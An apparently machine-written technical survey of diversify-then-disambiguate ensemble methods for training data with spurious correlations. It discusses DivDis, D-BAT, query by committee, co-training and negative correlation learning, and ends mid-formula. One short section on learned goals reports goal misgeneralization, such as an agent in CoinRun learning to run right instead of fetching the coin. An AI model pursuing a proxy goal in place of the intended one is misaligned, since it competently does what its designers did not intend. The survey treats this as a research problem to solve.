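# Diversify-then-disambiguate ensembles for underspecified training data

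## Training data that fits several rules equally well

A training algorithm builds a predictor from labelled examples, and often several rules fit those examples equally well. An ordinary training run returns one of these rules and gives no sign that others exist. Diversify-then-disambiguate methods instead train several predictors that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on other inputs. They then use a few extra labels, or a person's judgement, to choose which predictor to keep.

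The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape gets every picture right, and so does a rule based on the background, where green means cow and beige means camel. More pictures of the same kind would not show which rule the classifier follows, but a picture of a cow in the desert would, because the two rules label it differently. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used a milder version in which most cows stood in pastures and most camels in deserts. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed the exceptions and made it the running example for DivDis, one of the main methods of this family.

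Real data sets have the same defect. Lee and colleagues point to a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

### The terms

Here, a hypothesis is a function from inputs to labels that a trained predictor computes, and the intended hypothesis is the one the designers wanted. The source data are the labelled training examples. The target data are additional unlabelled inputs, usually from the setting where the system will operate. A spurious feature is a property of the input, such as the background, that predicts the label in the source data but not in general. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold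 in the future as it did in the past. This definition depends on people's expectations about the world, which the source data alone do not contain.

A spurious correlation is complete when the spurious feature predicts every source label, and incomplete when some source examples break it, such as a few cows on beaches. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the complete case formally. It assumes a set of human concepts $C_1, \dots, C_F$, with $C_1$ the intended one, where any two concepts have correlation 1 on the source distribution and less than 1 on the target distribution.

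Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a single model so as to minimise its average loss $\ell$ on the $n$ source examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Two settings of $\theta$ with the same average loss are equally good by this formula, even if they behave differently outside the training data. Average accuracy on held-out source data also doesn't measure behavior outside the source distribution, and when the correlation is incomplete, it hides failures on rare cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore group examples by combination of label and spurious feature and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the predictor does worst. On their bird-recognition set, a standard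 model reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

### The set of near-optimal hypotheses

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance on the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration $D$ of an infection. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

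$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I,$$

so early case counts fix only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Many pairs $(\beta, D)$ fit those counts equally well, and some of them predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the value of $D$ from which it starts.

Lee and colleagues turn the idea into two definitions. Let $p$ be a distribution over inputs and labels, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of available predictors, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of $f$ under $p$. The $\varepsilon$-optimal set is

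$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

with $p$ the source distribution and $\varepsilon$ small. Under a complete correlation even $\mathcal{F}^{0}$ contains both the animal rule and the background rule. It also contains a great many stranger functions, such as rules that go by the animal in some kinds of scenery and by the background in others, and nobody could list them all.

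The second definition reduces the set using an unlabelled dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$. Two members $f$ and $g$ of $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ are equivalent if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$, and the $\mathcal{D}\varepsilon$-optimal set is the set of equivalence classes. With two possible labels there are at most $2^n$ classes, however many predictors $\mathcal{F}$ contains. Which predictors share a class depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ has no cow on sand and no camel on grass, the animal rule and the background rule may well fall into one class, and a method that works with these classes cannot distinguish them.

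Both definitions assume that the intended hypothesis does well on the source data, which is not always true. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the spurious feature gives better source accuracy than the intended rule can. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse. The intended hypothesis would then lie outside $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ for small $\varepsilon$, and searching that set more thoroughly would not find it.

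### Why training more models is not enough

Training several models from different random starting points and comparing them may not reveal the alternative rules, because neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it on artificial data where they could quantify each feature's simplicity exactly. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In one of their datasets, a single threshold on one coordinate separates the two classes perfectly. In each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four pieces.

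To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the experimenters shuffled the values of some coordinates across examples and checked whether the output changed. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple coordinate. The networks did learn the complex features once the experimenters removed the simple one. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, but the networks still relied on the simple feature and made the resulting errors.

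Averaging the predictions of independently trained models helped somewhat, but Shah and colleagues found that on these datasets the ensemble still ignored every complex feature. If each run is biased toward the same features, the models all learn roughly the same rule.

It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define one and rigorously establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

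Some evidence seems to point the other way, showing that independent runs can differ and can even pick up distinct shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Ten models for detecting eye disease, again identical except for the seed, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The seed also affected how strongly a sentence-similarity predictor built on the language model BERT linked professions to gender, with the correlation to actual employment statistics ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs.

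These findings are probably compatible. Where one feature is far easier to learn than the rest, as in the data of Shah and colleagues, models learn it whatever the seed. Where several features are about equally easy, the seed affects which ones a model favors, but runs tend to differ only in how much they use a shortcut. Even the lowest figure for BERT, 0.3, is clearly above zero. In a toy problem with three equally informative coordinates, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models used a roughly even mix of all three, and none came close to a rule that uses a single coordinate. Random variation therefore makes the predictors differ somewhat, but it doesn't ensure that one of them is the intended hypothesis.

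### Why reweighting has nothing to reweight

Most earlier work on spurious features dealt with incomplete correlations, and its main tool was to give more weight to the examples that break the correlation. The group DRO method (distributionally robust optimisation over groups) of Sagawa and colleagues is a clear case. It replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group $g$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right],$$

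where $\hat P_g$ is the distribution of training examples in group $g$. If a few cows stand on sand, a background classifier has a high loss on that group, and the method pushes training away from it. Even then the model must not fit the training data perfectly: Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks drive the loss on every group to almost nothing, after which the maximum gives no guidance. They needed strong regularisation, meaning constraints that keep a network from fitting every example, to get the benefit.

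When the correlation is complete, the group of cows on sand is empty. The background rule and the animal rule both have zero loss on the two remaining groups. Each rule's maximum group loss is therefore zero, as is any weighted sum of its individual losses.

Methods that look for stable relationships have the same limitation. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the source data into environments, such as photographs from two countries, and looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other, the difference shows that the background is unreliable. If the figure is 100% in both countries, a classifier that relies on the background is optimal in both and passes the test. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, states that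 its success depends on spurious correlations that vary between environments.

### Learned goals

The same problem arises when a system learns a goal. An agent trained by reward learns behaviour that scores well in training, but several goals may explain the same high score. If the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training, it will competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent that always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. The competing hypotheses here are functions from situations to rewards. Daniels and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the problems of AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend) in which variables that were perfectly correlated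 in training are no longer so under new conditions.

### The test sets

Three collections, in the form Sagawa and colleagues gave them, serve as the common benchmarks for incomplete correlations.

| Test set | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
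| MultiNLI | whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | a negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow and contain a negation |

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenery from another collection, with backgrounds chosen so that 95% of the training birds of each kind have the matching one. In the validation and test sets, the backgrounds are evenly split for each kind of bird. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. In MultiNLI, crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and they often used words like "never" in contradictions, which produced the correlation.

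Researchers still use these datasets, with some reservations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. It also changes the mix of species in the smallest group, which notably lowers worst-group accuracy for most of the methods it compares. A good score for a group therefore does not guarantee a good score for every kind of example in it.

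Lee and colleagues made harder versions, marked "-CC" for complete correlation, by deleting from the source data every group that breaks the correlation. They used the original validation set, without its labels, as the target data. In Waterbirds-CC, half of the target birds of each kind are therefore on the "wrong" background. CelebA-CC uses different attribute pairs from ordinary CelebA, such as a slightly open mouth as the label and lipstick as the spurious feature, so results on the two are not directly comparable.

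Paired-image datasets make the two rules easy to see. Shah and colleagues built MNIST-CIFAR, in which each picture joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the training data, a zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks they tested relied on the digit alone. The target data also include zeros with trucks and ones with cars. Later variants combine other image collections, and one puts four images in each picture, all four of which predict the label.

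Unlike all of these, Camelyon17 has no deliberately planted shortcut. The task is to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes. The source data contain 455,954 labelled images, and another 600,000 or so unlabelled images come from a hospital not included in the source data. Camelyon17 is the closest to ordinary practice but also the hardest to interpret, because no one can say in advance which hypotheses the predictors should separate.

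### The argument in four premises

The case for diversify-then-disambiguate methods rests on four premises.

1. **Several hypotheses fit the source data, and the intended one is among them.** The experiments on random seeds and on simplicity bias make the existence of several hypotheses believable for a wide range of tasks. The surgeons' ink marks show how the intended one can be missing. If only one function achieves a low training loss, Lee and colleagues expect no diverse set of functions from their method.

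2. **Unlabelled inputs are available on which these hypotheses give different answers.** The "-CC" sets guarantee this by design. In practice someone must have collected pictures of cows in deserts, perhaps before anyone knew that the background would matter.

3. **Training can find a small set of predictors that contains the intended hypothesis, or one close to it.** Disagreement alone is easy to produce and proves little. Lee and colleagues give the example of a predictor that outputs the exact opposite of another on all target data: the two disagree everywhere and still depend on the same feature. The training objective has to reward a more useful kind of difference, and a handful of predictors has to be enough to represent a very large set.

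4. **Cheap information can pick that predictor out.** For the animal rule and the background rule, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough, provided that the person labelling it can recognise a cow. The label can only choose among the predictors that training has produced. If none of them goes by the animal, it selects whichever one happens to get that picture right.

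## Earlier methods that use disagreement between learners

Long before DivDis, researchers compared predictors with one another, mostly to reduce the number of labels needed or to make averaged predictions more accurate. Negative correlation learning resembles the "diversify" step, adding a term to the training loss that encourages differences between predictors. Query by committee corresponds to the "disambiguate" step because it requests labels for inputs on which predictors disagree. Co-training also compares predictors on unlabelled inputs, but it trains them to agree.

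### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee* (1992), set out to learn a rule from as few labels as possible. Their method works with the version space, the set of hypotheses in a class $\mathcal{C}$ that are consistent with every labelled example so far:

$$V_n = \{ c \in \mathcal{C} \mid c(x_i) = y_i \ \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n \}.$$

This is essentially the $\varepsilon$-optimal set with $\varepsilon = 0$, but defined on a finite sample instead of a distribution. Each new label removes the hypotheses that get it wrong. If all remaining hypotheses agree on an input, its label removes nothing. If they split evenly, the label removes half of them, whatever it is.

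The simplest case is the high-low game. The hidden rule is a threshold $w$ between 0 and 1, and an input $x$ has label 1 when $x \ge w$. The version space is the interval between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Labelling the midpoint halves this interval, but most randomly chosen inputs soon fall outside it, where their labels add no information. After ten labels, a hypothesis drawn at random from the interval has an average error of about 5.6% if the inputs were random and 0.03% if they were midpoints.

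For richer classes, nobody can compute which input splits the version space in half. Seung and colleagues therefore draw $2k$ hypotheses at random from it and label an input that $k$ of them call positive and $k$ negative. As $k$ grows, the procedure approaches exact halving. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed the version with two hypotheses:

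1. Draw an unlabelled input at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space and compare their predictions for that input.
3. If the predictions agree, discard the input. If they differ, obtain its label and remove every hypothesis that contradicts it.
4. Stop after a sufficiently long run of discarded inputs.

Suppose an input splits the version space into shares $F$ and $1-F$. The two hypotheses differ on it with probability $2F(1-F)$, and its label is worth

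$$H(F) = -F\log_2 F - (1-F)\log_2(1-F)$$

bits of information. An even split passes the filter half the time and yields one bit. A 99-to-1 split passes about 2% of the time and yields 0.08 bits.

Drawing inputs from a random stream matters for two reasons. Freund and colleagues recount an earlier attempt, by Baum and Lang, to have an algorithm construct its own queries for handwriting recognition. Many of the images it generated contained no recognisable character, so people could not label them. Freund and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. In a game with two thresholds, the version space is a rectangle, and an algorithm can keep halving it by asking only about one threshold. Each label then yields a full bit of information, but the error never falls below a constant because the other threshold is still unknown. Random inputs prevent this because inputs for both thresholds keep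 arriving.

The main result concerns the number of labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm reaches an error below $\varepsilon$ after fewer than

$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels. Here $m_0$ is a bound on the number of unlabelled inputs it draws, which grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. The number of labels therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The result needs several conditions:

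- The class has a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.
- Every query yields at least $g > 0$ bits on average, whatever the earlier queries were.
- The intended hypothesis is in the class, and the labels contain no errors. A single wrong label would remove the intended hypothesis for good.
- The intended hypothesis comes from a known probability distribution over the class. Freund and colleagues relax this condition to a distribution that is wrong by at most a constant factor.
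- The algorithm can draw hypotheses from the version space according to that distribution.

Freund and colleagues verified the condition on $g$ for perceptrons, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, but they assumed nearly uniform distributions and an initial phase in which every input gets a label. They left noisy labels and most other types of classifier as open problems.

Training two neural networks from different random seeds does not meet the sampling condition. If simplicity bias makes both networks rely on the background, as it made Shah and colleagues' networks rely on the simplest coordinate, both will label a cow in the desert as a camel. Step 3 then discards that picture, even though its label would have exposed the mistake. Step 4 makes this worse by ending the search after a long run of agreement. For a tolerated error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the search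 ends before the first query if the networks agree on the first 419 pictures.

Diversify-then-disambiguate methods train their predictors to disagree, whereas query by committee relies on random draws to produce disagreement. Query by committee also draws new hypotheses after every label, so its error can keep falling as long as the conditions hold. DivDis trains its ensemble once, ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far the heads' predictions differ, and uses the labels of the top few to choose a head. Because there are so few heads to choose from, very few labels can be enough, but the error cannot fall below that of the best head.

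### Co-training

In Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, each input has two parts, or views. Their example is a web page, where one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. They assume that either view would be enough to classify the page. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two views, there are then functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

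$$f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2) = y$$

for every input that can occur. Unlabelled pages help because they rule out pairs of functions that contradict each other. If a candidate $f_1$ calls a page a course home page and a candidate $f_2$ does not, the two cannot both be right, and nobody has to label the page to find this out.

The algorithm trains one classifier on each view using a handful of labels. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and these pages join the training set for both. Blum and Mitchell tried it on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, starting with 12 labels. The combined classifier had an error of 11.1% when trained on those labels alone and 5.0% after co-training. A classifier that never labelled a page as a course home page would have had an error of 22%. The link classifier barely improved, from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell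 tested only one category on one dataset, and they called for further experiments.

Their theoretical result is much stronger and depends on a conditional-independence assumption. Given the correct label, the two views must be independent of each other:

$$\Pr[x_1 = \hat{x}_1 \mid x_2 = \hat{x}_2] = \Pr[x_1 = \hat{x}_1 \mid f_2(x_2) = f_2(\hat{x}_2)],$$

and the same with the views exchanged. Among course home pages, then, the words on a page would carry no information about the words in the links to it. Now take a weak rule on the first view, such as "pages containing the word *handouts* are course home pages", and use it to label the second view. Many of these labels will be wrong. Under the assumption, however, the mistakes are random with respect to the second view once the true class is fixed, and an algorithm that tolerates random label noise can learn the correct function anyway. Blum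 and Mitchell prove that such a weak rule plus unlabelled data is enough. They take the strength of this conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. If it held, the only pairs of functions compatible with the unlabelled data would be the correct pair, its exact reverse and the two pairs that give every input the same label.

Co-training encourages classifiers to agree, which is unhelpful when a spurious feature is completely correlated with the label. In classifying cows and camels, for example, one view could be the animal's shape and the other the background. Each view is sufficient to predict the label in the source data, and the shape of a cow may well be independent of the look of the grass, so both of co-training's assumptions can hold. Co-training would therefore accept the background as a second valid source of evidence. Given a picture of a cow in the desert, the background classifier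 would confidently predict "camel", and the picture would enter the training set with that label. A diversify-then-disambiguate method needs the two classifiers to disagree on that picture.

Co-training and diversify-then-disambiguate make opposite assumptions about the unlabelled data. Blum and Mitchell define the compatibility of a pair of hypotheses as one minus the probability that they disagree, and their analysis of co-training assumes a compatibility of 1. This means the correct pair has a mix rate of zero, where the mix rate is the share of unlabelled inputs on which two hypotheses disagree. Diversify-then-disambiguate requires a mix rate above zero between the intended hypothesis and its rivals. An unlabelled dataset cannot satisfy both assumptions for the same pair, so a practitioner has to know which kind of data they have before choosing a method.

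### Negative correlation learning

An ensemble is often more accurate than its members because their errors partly cancel when someone averages the predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby gave the exact relationship for squared error in 1995, and Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, built their analysis on it. For $M$ predictors with outputs $f_i$, average output $\bar f$ and target $t$,

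$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

An ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus the ambiguity, which measures how far the members' predictions spread around their average.

Suppose the target is 0 and two predictors output 1 and −0.5. Their squared errors are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. The ensemble outputs the mean prediction, 0.25. Each member lies 0.75 away from that, so the ambiguity is 0.75², or 0.5625. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average error gives 0.0625, which equals the ensemble's squared error, 0.25².

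Negative correlation learning rewards this spread directly. In Liu and Yao (1999), *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, the networks train in parallel, and each has a penalty added to its own error:

$$e_i = \tfrac12 (f_i - t)^2 + \lambda\,(f_i - \bar f)\sum_{j \ne i}(f_j - \bar f).$$

Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the last sum equals $-(f_i - \bar f)$ and the whole penalty is $-\lambda(f_i - \bar f)^2$. This is the member's contribution to the ambiguity, with a minus sign. The penalty began as a heuristic, and Brown and colleagues later connected it to the decomposition. They also found that the original derivation mistakenly treated $\bar f$ as a constant, but correcting this only rescales $\lambda$.

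With the original calculation, the gradient for member $i$ is

$$(f_i - t) - \lambda (f_i - \bar f).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ each network learns on its own. In the example the gradients are 1 and −0.5, so both predictions move towards the target. At $\lambda = 1$ the gradient is $\bar f - t = 0.25$ for both, so training lowers both predictions. This brings the ensemble average closer to the target but moves the member at −0.5 further away.

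No choice of $\lambda$ removes the conflict between fitting the labelled examples and disagreeing on them. The ensemble's error cannot be negative, so the ambiguity on a labelled example cannot exceed the members' average error on it, and is zero if every member fits the example exactly. The animal rule and the background rule agree on every source picture, so rewarding diversity on those pictures can only make one of them less accurate.

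A moderate reward for disagreement can still make the ensemble's average more accurate, despite its drawbacks. Brown and colleagues report significant improvements over ensembles of separately trained members and results competitive with several other standard methods. At full strength, however, the reward makes the ensemble train like a single large model. According to *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* (2009), the method is prone to fitting noise in the training data because this model has no regularisation.

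### Learner collusion

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, showed how badly this can go with modern networks. They define diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble, for practically any smooth loss function, and train on

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta} = (1-\beta)\,\overline{\text{ERR}} + \beta\,\text{ERR},$$

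where $\overline{\text{ERR}}$ is the members' average loss and $\text{ERR}$ is the loss of the ensemble. Setting $\beta = 0$ trains the members independently, and $\beta = 1$ trains them jointly for the quantity that people actually care about, the ensemble's loss. Joint training ought to win. On the image collection ImageNet it lost with all eight network designs they tried, by between 4 and 14 percentage points of test accuracy. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, for instance, reached 68.1% with independent training and 62.7% with joint training.

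In the earlier example, adding 0.75 to the prediction of 1 and subtracting 0.75 from the prediction of −0.5 leaves the average at 0.25 and the ensemble error at 0.0625, but quadruples the ambiguity to 2.25. The measured diversity increases even though neither predictor has learned a new feature of the input. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

They looked for it in four regression datasets. Near $\beta = 1$, the measured diversity rose sharply, often well above the ensemble's own error. Subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, with the constants chosen to leave the ensemble's output unchanged, typically removed around half of the diversity. Randomly removing a few members also hurt jointly trained ensembles far more than others, as one would expect if the members' errors had been cancelling. The remaining diversity could be genuine, or it could come from offsets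 that vary between inputs, which this test does not detect. The problem occurred mostly at values of $\beta$ close to 1, so these findings are compatible with the good results that Brown and colleagues got with weaker penalties.

### Disagreement on inputs without labels

Diversity and accuracy conflict because both are measured on the same examples. An unlabelled input has no training error for disagreement to increase. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for its method, D-BAT. It notes that diversity derived from the members' prediction errors has to be traded against individual accuracy. D-BAT requires disagreement only on a separate set of inputs from outside the training distribution.

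Chen, Jiang and Yao (2019), in *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning*, had already applied the correlation term of negative correlation learning to unlabelled data, and found that this improved performance when labels were scarce. The larger change in DivDis is that it keeps one predictor after training and discards the others. When two predictors disagree on a two-way question, at least one of them is wrong, even if the label is unknown. That error still harms an ensemble that averages its members, but it doesn't matter in DivDis if the predictor that made it is discarded.

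Moving the disagreement to the target data does not remove every difficulty. One predictor can still merely reverse another's answers, a problem that resembles learner collusion. Target data also usually contain inputs that resemble the source data, such as the Waterbirds-CC birds on matching backgrounds, where the bird rule and the background rule agree. A loss that also requires disagreement on those pictures conflicts with the source labels, much as a diversity reward on the training set does.

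## Training predictors to disagree: DivDis, D-BAT and ACE

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train several predictors on the source labels and add a loss that compares their answers on unlabelled target data. The DivDis loss is lowest when the answers are statistically independent, and the D-BAT loss is lowest when they are opposite on every input. ACE requires opposite answers only on a preset fraction of the inputs, the ones where the predictors already differ most.

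### An example with two features

Suppose every input has two binary features, $a$ and $b$. The source data contains only the inputs $(0,0)$ with label 0 and $(1,1)$ with label 1. In the target data, all four combinations are equally common. In the cows and camels example, $a$ could be the background and $b$ the animal.

A predictor that fits the source data must give the correct label on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but it can give either label on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Exactly four functions do this: $a$, $b$, "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$". Suppose $a$ is the easier feature and head 1 has learned it. The designers want head 2 to compute $b$.

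The function "not $a$", which reverses head 1's answers, is an undesirable alternative. It gets every source label wrong, but how much this prevents a head from learning it depends on the training objective.

### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis uses one network with a shared part, which turns an input into features, and several heads, which turn the features into predictions. Each training step draws a batch of source examples and a batch of target inputs, then adjusts all the weights to reduce

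$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)\Big].$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual classification loss on the source labels. The other two terms use only the target batch.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$:

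$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i) \otimes p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \ln (p/q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The first distribution is how often each pair of answers occurs on the target batch, and the product is how often each pair would occur if the two heads' answers were independent.

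If head 1 computes $a$ and head 2 computes $b$, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time. Each head gives each answer half the time, and $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, so the mutual information is zero. If head 2 computes "not $a$", only the pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ occur, half the time each, and the mutual information is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}.$$

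An exact copy of $a$ also has 0.69 nats of mutual information with $a$. Anyone who knows head 1's answer can work out the answer of a copy or an exact opposite, so neither adds information. Lee and colleagues therefore chose independence over plain opposition. Of the four functions that fit the source data, only $b$ has zero mutual information with $a$. The functions "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$" each share 0.22 nats with $a$.

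A head that answers 1 on every target input also has zero mutual information with head 1, because a constant is independent of everything. The last term guards against this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

This term compares the proportions of a head's answers with proportions $p(y)$ that the experimenter sets in advance, usually to match the source labels. If $p(y)$ is half and half, the constant head has a loss of 0.69 and $b$ has a loss of zero. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional and report that results depend little on the exact choice of $p(y)$. They set $\lambda_1$ to 10 in most experiments and to 1,000 on the text dataset MultiNLI-CC.

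"Diversify and Disambiguate" tracks training on a continuous version of the two-feature problem. The inputs are points in a plane, with source points in two opposite quadrants and target points in all four. At first the cross-entropy fell, and both heads looked like the solution that standard training finds. Then the mutual information fell, and each head settled on a different coordinate. With 20 linear heads, the boundaries spread over the whole range of straight lines that fit the source data, including the diagonal.

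A DivDis training step takes only roughly twice the time and memory of a standard step, because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Extra heads add almost nothing to this. On one set of small collage images, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496.

Pagliardini and colleagues raise two objections to mutual information. The practical one is that it is defined over a collection of inputs, so computing it properly takes all or much of the target data. With a single input in the batch, the estimate is zero whatever the heads predict. This matters less with batches of ordinary size. Daniels and colleagues, who re-ran DivDis for comparison, used 64 target inputs per step, at which size two unrelated heads would have an estimated mutual information of about 0.01 nats by chance, which is small compared with 0.69. Such batches are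 harder to fit in memory with large language models. Daniels and colleagues got around this by computing the whole batch's outputs without gradients, then recomputing them with gradients in small pieces.

The theoretical objection concerns target data that contain only $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. On those inputs $b$ is the opposite of $a$, so the mutual information is 0.69 and the loss penalises the function the designers want. Pagliardini and colleagues demonstrated this on the plane, with unlabelled points only in the two quadrants that the source data lack. They fixed one classifier with a horizontal boundary and rotated a second one. Disagreement was greatest for the vertical boundary, as intended, but mutual information was lowest for the diagonal. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong measure in theory, which is too broad, because the target points in the version that Lee and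 colleagues used cover all four quadrants, and there the vertical boundary has zero mutual information with the horizontal one. The DivDis loss therefore suits some mixtures of target inputs and fails on others.

### D-BAT: the worst case among hypotheses that fit

D-BAT stands for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. Its loss comes from a bound on how badly a trained predictor could do on the target data.

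Let $h_1$ be a predictor obtained by standard training and $h^*$ the intended hypothesis. Let $\mathcal{L}_T(f, g)$ be the average loss between the answers of $f$ and $g$ on target inputs, and $\mathcal{H}_S$ the set of functions that fit the source data as well as possible. Nobody can compute $\mathcal{L}_T(h_1, h^*)$, the target error of $h_1$, without target labels. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function is optimal on both the source and the target data, so that $h^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}_S$. It follows that

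$$\mathcal{L}_T(h_1, h^*) \;\le\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_S} \mathcal{L}_T(h_1, h).$$

The right-hand side needs no target labels. D-BAT trains its second predictor to be the function that attains the maximum, which disagrees with $h_1$ as much as possible on the target data while still fitting the source data. If $h_1$ is badly wrong, the intended hypothesis must be far from $h_1$, so adding a predictor that is also far from $h_1$ makes the ensemble more likely to contain one close to the intended hypothesis.

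The maximum resembles "discrepancy", which researchers in domain adaptation use to bound errors on a new data distribution. The usual definitions don't restrict the maximum to functions that fit the source data. Adding that restriction tightens the bound when the source and target tasks are closely related.

In the two-feature example, $\mathcal{H}_S$ consists of the four functions listed earlier. On the target data, $a$ disagrees with $b$ on half of the inputs, and with "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$" on a quarter each. The maximum disagreement with $a$ is therefore one half, reached by $b$. "Not $a$" is excluded because it doesn't fit the source data, even though it disagrees with $a$ on every input.

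Gradient descent cannot search $\mathcal{H}_S$ directly, so Pagliardini and colleagues replace the strict requirement to fit the source data with an ordinary loss. They also minimise a measure of agreement in place of maximising disagreement. The second predictor then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_S(h_2) + \alpha\, \mathcal{A}_T(h_1, h_2),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the classification loss on the source labels and $\mathcal{A}_T$ is the average over target inputs of

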